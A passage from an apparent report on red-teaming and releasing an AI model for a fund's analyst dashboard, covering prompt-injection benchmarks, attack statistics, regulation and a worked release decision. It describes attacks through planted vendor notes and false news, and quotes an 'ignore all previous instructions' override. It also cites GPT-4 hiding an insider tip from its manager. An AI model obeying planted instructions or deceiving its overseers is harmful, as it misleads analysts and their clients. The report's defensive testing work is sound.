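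A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, reports a test with an automated attack tool that learns from its successes. The tool never succeeded against most of the models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A dashboard team should first run its attack tool against a version without defences. If the tool fails there too, its failure against the defended version is not evidence that the defences work.

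A useful test report states who or what attacked the dashboard, how many attempts they had, and what they knew about the defences. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no successful attacks" is the result of an afternoon of testing or a month of it.

### Measuring lost usefulness

*Indirect Prompt Injections* reports two measures of usefulness with the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when the data contains one. On AgentDojo, an agent running on GPT-4o gave these results:

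| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| A model that removes suspicious text from tool results | 74% | 69% | 0% |

The detector cut the attack success rate to 8% but also halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. As the first row shows, the agent without a defence also completed far fewer of its users' tasks when the data contained an injection. The zero in the last row comes from fixed attacks, which the paper criticises as too weak.

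Sakib and colleagues found that withholding tools that seemed unnecessary for the task stopped every attack in both locations, but this defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed even more, from 64.6% to 27.1%.

An agent can also look safe because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that none of its AgentDojo attacks succeeded under the normal instructions, but in the logs the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The paper therefore also tested a prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own, and counted attempts at the harmful action even if the agent got the details wrong. Similarly, a dashboard assistant that answered every question with advice to consult a professional would be almost impossible to steer, but the analyst would stop using it.

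For a dashboard, ordinary tasks should include finding the right figure, reporting a genuine warning and changing a recommendation when confirmed news justifies it. The team should test these tasks with the defences on and off, measure the delay they add, and report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate for any filter it uses.

### What public benchmarks cover

The closest ready-made test is the banking part of *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives an agent 11 tools and pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of nine attacker goals, for 144 cases. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), 11 of the 16 tasks leave some detail for the agent to fill in. Most dashboard questions do too, which makes it easier for planted data to affect the result.

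A team can run AgentDojo with little effort. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages it for a free testing framework, and CAISI has published a version with bug fixes and extra attacks. Researchers can also adapt the banking tasks to other goals, as *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) did to study leaks of personal data. But Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed attacks like AgentDojo's standard ones had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a failure is still a clear warning. The attackers' goals in the banking tasks are also actions such as payments, so the tests would not catch a read-only assistant whose advice an attacker had steered.

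*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacks cover 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. The organisers published the testing software but only some of the attacks on open models, and they run the full set on request. Withholding the rest makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also means a dashboard team can't download the full set.

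TraderBench tests trading agents with manipulated prices, not manipulated text. It adds noise or false technical signals to cryptocurrency prices and scores the agent's returns and risk. Seven of the 12 models in its main results scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 under every condition. Yuan and colleagues think these models were trading very little or holding what they had bought, so the manipulation had few or no trades to affect. Gemma 3 27B scored highest on normal prices, at 62.7, but fell to 34.2 with noise added. The trading part has only six tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

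Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, tested whether models can find the truth in cryptocurrency markets, where false information is common. The models had to answer 178 questions with checkable answers, using 23 tools that included web search and direct access to blockchain records. The correct answer was always available through the tools. GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, with 67.4%, based on its majority answer from five runs. Junior analysts scored 80%, but there were only 16 of them and they answered only a tenth of the questions.

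The models used web search for 55.5% of their tool calls, even when a specialised tool led directly to the answer. A dashboard team could likewise record which sources the assistant consults as well as what it concludes. The benchmark can't be used to measure how often attacks succeed, because nobody planted the false information and there is no clean version to compare with. Dai and colleagues also warn against counting a model as correct when only one of several attempts is right, since an analyst who asks once sees only one of those attempts.

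*FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures only a model's usefulness, using 613 financial requests that involve 65 real tools. The researchers started from 10,000 logged conversations with an assistant in a Chinese investment app, added synthetic cases, and had financial experts review the results. The best of six models chose exactly the expected tools in about 26% of cases. The benchmark contains no attacks, but a firm could use the same method to build ordinary tasks from its own logs.

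None of these benchmarks contains the firm's own widgets, and neither does Agent Security Bench, which includes a simulated financial analyst. The team has to build the test cases that matter most to a dashboard: false reports paired with true ones, notes planted in its vendors' datasets, altered widget descriptions, and questions its analysts ask. It also has to write rules for scoring advice, since the public tests mostly score actions, returns or factual answers.

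### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 attempts, p is 1.98%, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 2%. So even if all 150 attempts fail, the attack could still work about one time in 50.

Even a much lower rate adds up when an attack reaches many answers. If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent exposures is

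1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The lowest rate for any model in the public contest was 0.5%, so this rate isn't unusually high. A single post could produce 200 exposures if it appeared in every answer to ten analysts who each asked 20 questions. The table combines the two calculations.

| Independent attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 exposures at that rate |
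|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

The test can't exclude these worst cases, though the true rate may be much lower. To be confident of keeping the chance of any success below 5%, a team would need about 11,700 attempts with no successes, for one attack goal and one version of the product. Few teams will do that by hand, which is a good reason to limit the damage a successful attack can cause.

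Repeated attempts at the same question are probably not independent, as in the Claude Code test. If a team asks 15 questions ten times each, the upper bound is therefore between 2%, for 150 independent attempts, and 18%, for 15. Wang and Saxena's two most effective reports worked in all 150 runs on 15 stocks. The researchers cautiously counted only the 15 stocks as independent observations and concluded that each report would work on at least 82% of similar stocks. A team with a limited budget will usually learn more from a new question or attack text than from another repeat.

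Repeating an attack is still useful because it can reveal successes that a single attempt would miss. When CAISI tried each of its five attack goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Assuming that the attempts were independent would have overstated the increase, as with Gray Swan's figures for repeated attacks.

The same caution applies to the 63%. If 0.5% of posts fool the assistant every time and the rest never do, one post has only a 0.5% chance of any success, but a successful post makes all 200 answers misleading. The expected number of misleading answers is still one (200 × 0.005), but 200 misleading answers from the same post could push many analysts towards the same trade.

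### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the dashboard, and many of the changes that could invalidate it don't look like security changes. A retest is needed after any of these:

- a new model, or an update by the provider to the existing one
- a change to the system prompt, the order of the context or the software that connects the model to its tools
- a new widget or data source, or a new group of people who can write to an existing one
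- a changed widget or tool description
- a change in how the dashboard searches, ranks or shortens what it retrieves
- a new permission, such as web search, remote images or saving answers as widgets
- another program that starts to act on the assistant's answers
- a new filter, a different threshold or a rewrite of the code that contains a defence

The last item has a precedent in the Bankr case, where a rewrite left out the block that had stopped the service from obeying Grok. An automated test of the new version could have caught the omission before the May transfer.

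The team doesn't have to repeat every test after each change. If it changes a description, it mainly needs to rerun the tests on descriptions and on how the assistant chooses widgets. If it switches to a new model, it needs to run the full set, including the tests with adaptive testers. Sakib and colleagues found that a model's results on three sets of tasks correctly predicted the riskier location for an attack on the fourth set 77% of the time, so earlier results can suggest where to look first in a new application of the same model. The pattern did not carry over to unfamiliar model families.

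To notice changes made after testing, the firm needs a record of the version it tested, including the exact model, prompts, descriptions and permissions. Software can compare this record with the live dashboard every day and hold back a changed description until someone has tested it. If the provider can change a model without changing its name, running a small set of attacks and ordinary questions every day might reveal the change.

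The dashboard can also become less safe without changing. The old result may no longer hold once attackers have a stronger model or a newly published technique, just as Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score did not hold against a better attacker. The team should therefore repeat the adaptive part of the test on a schedule, using the best attacking models it can get.

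## Risk frameworks, financial rules and the release decision

After testing, the firm has to decide whether analysts may use the assistant, and for what. The tests might show that a false post changed the assistant's advice in half of the runs, or that all 600 attempts to extract the fund's holdings failed. The risk frameworks and financial rules described below help with parts of the decision, but none sets an attack success rate above which a firm must withhold a product. The firm has to choose its own limit, preferably before it sees the results.

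### The FINOS framework

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) publishes the *AI Governance Framework*, a voluntary catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial firms. Version 3 came out on October 26, 2026.

FINOS's prompt-injection entry, as it stood in May, describes a danger very close to the one on the analyst's dashboard. In one example, a malicious prompt inside a third-party market report manipulates the summary an analyst receives. The entry sets no test or acceptable failure rate. It also covers only planted prompts, so it would not apply to an invented report about detained ships.

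The main technical control is an "AI firewall", software that inspects what enters and leaves the model. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management* calls for firms to screen inputs and answers, limit what agents may do, and keep detailed logs, but lets each firm decide how to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Its example of an attack is a chatbot user who tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the chief executive's contact details, which is far easier to catch than the payment description that got past bunq's guardrails.

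In a separate set of controls for AI systems, FINOS states the requirement more strongly. The system "MUST" include an AI firewall that screens inputs for prompt injection, with centrally managed and versioned rules. But a firm could meet this requirement with a detector that misses nearly every attack. The versioning requirement may prove more useful, because an investigator will want to know which rules were running when the system gave a bad answer.

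The control titled "Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases" mostly concerns a firm's own wikis and document stores, and its purpose is to keep confidential material from leaking through the model. Despite the title, a firm that implements it has not sanitised outside data such as its news feed.

### OWASP and NIST

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the security risks of applications built on language models. For its 2026 list, published in August, OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents and kept prompt injection in first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach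 public databases. This may be true, though the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. A firm therefore can't tell much from the ranking about how often its dashboard will be attacked.

OWASP's design advice tells developers to assume that the model will eventually follow planted instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

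False information fits better under the seventh entry, "misinformation", which covers wrong output credible enough to influence a decision, whatever caused it. The remedies include grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them. A team that works only through the prompt-injection entry could leave false reports untested, although they were by far the more successful attack on Wang and Saxena's trading agent.

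OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents. According to Respan, a software vendor, the first list applies while the model is a component of an application, and the second applies once it has tools, memory and effects of its own. An assistant that queries widgets and saves its answers to the dashboard is somewhere in between, and OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers prompt injection in two voluntary documents, neither of which sets a passing score. Its Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, describes indirect prompt injection and suggests testing a system's resistance with deliberate attacks. Its classification of attacks on machine learning, from March 2025, advises designers to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources.

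### Binding rules and guidance

The binding rules below cover a firm's advice, orders, suppliers and records in general, so they apply to an assistant steered by prompt injection even though none of them mentions it. The table lists the main rules, together with guidance that supervisors expect firms to consider. FINRA regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Binding? | What it asks for |
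|---|---|---|---|
| US Investment Advisers Act and SEC rules | Investment advisers, including the fund's manager | Yes | Care and loyalty towards the fund; if registered, written compliance procedures with a yearly review |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers | Yes | Supervision of staff and their work, with or without AI |
| SEC Regulation Best Interest | US brokers advising retail customers | Yes | Reasonable care in each recommendation |
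| SEC market access rule | US brokers with direct access to an exchange | Yes | Automatic limits that apply before an order reaches the market |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, investment firms and most fund managers | Yes | Technology testing, incident reports, a supplier register and set contract terms |
| EU standards for algorithmic trading | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | Testing, limits on orders, monitoring and an off switch |
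| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses, such as scoring a person's credit | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | Logs, human oversight and protection against attacks |
| UK model risk principles (SS1/23) | Mainly larger banks | Supervisory expectation | Validation and monitoring of models |
| Singapore's notices on technology risk | Financial institutions | Yes | Reliable critical systems and fast incident reports |
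| Singapore's AI risk guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Financial institutions | No | An inventory of AI uses, and controls in proportion to risk |

If a planted post leads a broker's AI assistant to give a customer bad advice, the broker's compliance with Regulation Best Interest would depend on whether it took reasonable care. A record of tests, known weaknesses and corrections could therefore matter a great deal. The rule applies only to recommendations, and an answer is more likely to count as one the more it is tailored to the customer and urges a particular trade. FINRA's older suitability rule covers many recommendations to institutions.

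The market access rule matters most for trading agents. The broker must keep its trading limits under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's agent. But the broker chooses how large the limits are, and a sale of 40,000 Ocean Lines shares that stays within them will go through even if the agent sold because of a false report of a detention.

US guidance on model risk no longer covers these assistants. Ren and colleagues report that bank regulators replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, on April 17, 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside the new version. FINOS agrees on the exclusion but describes SR 11-7 as still applying to traditional models. FINOS also stresses that banks using generative AI still have duties under other regimes, such as New York's cybersecurity rules and supervisors' expectations about suppliers.

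DORA, which has applied since January 2025, probably covers the vendor's shipping dataset as well as the assistant, because its definition of technology services includes data services that a provider supplies continuously through its systems. A financial firm that uses such a supplier remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

The AI Act comes closest to naming prompt injection. Its cybersecurity article for high-risk systems mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. But neither investment research nor algorithmic trading is listed as a high-risk use, so the article's requirements would usually not apply to the analyst's assistant. A July 2026 amendment also postponed these requirements.

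In the UK, a firm's relevant duties come from general rules, such as the Consumer Duty for retail products and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable. FINOS treats generative and agentic AI as covered by the UK model risk principles, so a bank operating in London and New York faces different expectations for the same assistant. The UK government's voluntary AI cybersecurity code of January 2025 does list indirect prompt injection as a risk. In Singapore, a firm can depart from the central bank's guidelines without breaking the law, but supervisors consider how well it follows them.

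*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes 12 non-binding practices that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, put out for consultation in June. The practices include keeping a central inventory of a firm's AI systems and strengthening its checks on suppliers.

### Third-party widgets as suppliers

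A firm that adds a widget takes on a supplier, even if an analyst connected the widget in two minutes. The supplier can influence the assistant through the data it provides, the widget's description and any software that comes with the widget.

FINOS distinguishes remote MCP servers, which run on the provider's machines, from local ones, which run on the user's computer with the user's permissions and usually without authentication. It warns firms not to assume that controls designed for remote servers also protect local ones. It is even more concerned about shared "skills", which are packages of instructions that some assistants load straight into the system prompt, often with scripts attached. A skill described as read-only analysis can contain a script that copies files. OpenBB's Copilot also uses skills, so firms should review skills from outside as carefully as they review software.

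The table gives questions for a data vendor and terms that a contract could include.

| Question | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Who can write to each field, and where does the vendor get its data? | A list of sources, with notice before the vendor adds one |
| What does the vendor remove or change before delivery? | Disclosure of the cleaning rules, and access to the original text for a fixed period |
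| Who can edit the widget's description and tool definitions? | Fixed versions that change only after the firm approves |
| How does the vendor withdraw a false item? | A correction that carries the item's identifier |
| How soon will the firm hear about a break-in? | Notice within hours, including which records an intruder could have changed |
| May the firm test the feed? | A test copy in which the firm can plant harmless marked text |

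The firm can use the identifier to find every answer that used the false item. Without it, the firm would correct the database but leave the error in memos that analysts had already written.

For important functions, DORA already requires related contract terms, including security measures, audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. A small fund may have little power to negotiate with a large vendor. If the vendor will not say who can write to the notes column, the fund can still keep that column out of the assistant's context.

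Responsibility for a poisoned feed depends on whom the firm is answering to. Regulators and clients will hold the financial firm to its own duties. EU securities regulators took this position on trading algorithms in a February 2026 briefing. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, the briefing leaves the firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from a third party.

Whether the firm can recover its loss from the vendor depends on their contract. If an intruder lowered the cargo figures inside the vendor's systems, the vendor may have broken a promise about security. If the vendor accurately passed on a false social post, it may have delivered what the firm bought. Data contracts also commonly exclude any guarantee of accuracy and limit damages, sometimes to the fees paid. A vendor that charges $60,000 a year might then owe no more than that for a decision that cost the fund $500,000. The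 fund would also need records to show that the false item caused the decision.

### Reconstructing a steered recommendation

Suppose the fund sells its Ocean Lines shares and discovers two days later that the detention was invented. An archive of the social feed can show that the false post existed that morning, but not whether the assistant's query returned it.

Ren and colleagues found the same gap in research on trading agents. Many studies control which data were available on each date, but among those that examine an agent's inputs, they found none that records which inputs each decision used and where each input came from. They identified one system that logs the path from evidence to trade, NextFund, and it measures performance. No study recorded more than three of the five elements they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link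 from order to intent, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention.

One person classified the studies, many of them from summaries, so Ren and colleagues call the results provisional. The results also describe published research, and brokers may keep better logs. But a firm can't assume that a research agent framework will record what an investigator needs.

For the Ocean Lines recommendation, a useful record might look like this. The details are invented.

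| What the firm records | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Each input and its source | The post exactly as the model received it, the account, the times of posting and retrieval, and the query | Whether the false report was in the context |
| Items left out | The company's denial, which a length limit cut off | Whether the firm's own software removed the correction |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, widget descriptions and filter rules | What was running at the time |
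| Tool calls and answer | Four widget queries, then advice to sell that cites the post | How the false report reached the analyst |
| Human action | The analyst approved the sale two minutes later without opening the citation | Whether anyone checked |
| Outside records | The broker's confirmation and the port authority's statement | What the fund sold, and that the report was false |

The record of each answer should include the full text of the input. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging a summary of each tool's output and raising an alert when a sensitive operation follows the retrieval of outside content. Such an alert could catch an attempt to send out the fund's holdings, but a summary might omit the one sentence that changed the advice. To save space, the firm can store each article once and identify it in each record by a digital fingerprint.

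The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, usually hid from its manager that it had traded on an insider tip. Rerunning the request is more informative, but one rerun isn't enough, because in another study they cite, leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Suppose the assistant advises selling in 11 of 20 reruns with the post and 1 of 20 without it. That would be strong evidence that the post made that advice more likely, although it couldn't prove what caused the original answer.

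An investigator should also look for later answers that the false report affected. If the analyst saved the first answer as a widget, the assistant may have used that answer again after the vendor deleted the post. Waiting for a loss before investigating would miss many cases, since the median loss from successful attacks was zero in the trading-team study by Na and colleagues.

US brokers must store electronic records so that any change leaves a trace. Ren and colleagues note that neither this rule nor the AI Act's logging duty settles whether a model's prompts and retrieved text count as records. A firm can keep them anyway, but the logs will contain the fund's positions, so they need restricted access.

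### A release decision for the Ocean Lines assistant

The fund should first write down which failures it could accept. Lending Agent's *Prompt injection*, the documentation for a demonstration loan application, classes a strange or incoherent reply as acceptable, but not a change to the application that the customer did not authorise. Ordinary code decides on each loan, so a manipulated model can't approve one. The fund can't completely copy this division between model and code, because the assistant's advice is the product and a persuasive wrong answer can do harm.

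Suppose the fund sets two absolute conditions: no test attack may send its holdings outside or place an order that nobody requested. For false reports, which no test will reduce to zero, it sets a limit on the expected yearly loss:

expected loss = exposures × steering effect × share of steered answers that lead to a sale × loss per sale

It expects the assistant to read 50 false reports a year about shares the fund holds. Selling all 40,000 Ocean Lines shares at $50 and buying them back 5% higher would cost $100,000, and the fund uses this as the loss for every holding. In testing, a rule against recommending a sale on the word of one anonymous source cut the steering effect to 6 percentage points. The fund also calculates the loss at 50 points, in case an attacker finds a way around the rule. It will accept an expected loss of up to $50,000 at the measured rate and $500,000 at the higher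 one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| What the assistant may do | Steered answers that lead to a sale | Expected loss at 6 points | Expected loss at 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise one analyst | 10% | $30,000 | $250,000 |
| Write to a dashboard that five analysts read | 41% | $123,000 | $1.02 million |
| Trade without a cap | 100% | $300,000 | $2.5 million |
| Trade at most 4,000 shares on unverified evidence | 100%, at a tenth of the size | $30,000 | $250,000 |

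The 41% is the chance that at least one of five analysts acts, if each independently has a 10% chance of acting. Saving an answer to a shared dashboard therefore quadruples the expected loss, even though the model is no more vulnerable to injection.

The decision for the read-only version is to release it with restrictions. Its expected loss is within both limits. In the first round of tests, 4 of 600 attacks put the fund's holdings into a web search, which broke an absolute condition. The team then blocked remote images and made the software write search queries from the analyst's request alone, and 600 new attacks failed. It also removed the vendor's notes column, because a planted note had made the assistant omit cancelled contracts in nearly half of its answers. Analysts now have to look up the vendor's warnings about provisional figures themselves.

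**Editing is restricted to private drafts.** Editing the shared dashboard exceeds both limits, so the assistant may only write drafts that are visible to the analyst who asked for them. This brings the expected loss back to that of the first row. Software keeps saved drafts out of the context for later questions. An analyst must open a draft's sources before sharing the draft.

Trading is withheld from the release. A cap would bring the loss from false reports within the limits, but in 2 of 600 attempts, testers made the agent buy a thinly traded share that nobody had asked about. An attacker who already owned such a share could profit by selling it to the fund. The agent may therefore only draft orders, and an analyst must approve the exact order before software sends it.

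The fund could reconsider once ordinary software, not the model, authorises each order. In a small test that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent with no such check accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. A version with a separate authorisation layer accepted none of them and still allowed all eight legitimate actions. Its developers present the test only as a demonstration of the mechanism, so the fund would have to repeat its own tests.

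A low expected loss doesn't excuse a breach of the law, so compliance staff check the supervision, supplier and record-keeping duties separately. The head of research, who did not build the assistant, then signs the release decision. It expires after six months, or earlier if the model, the widgets or the permissions change.
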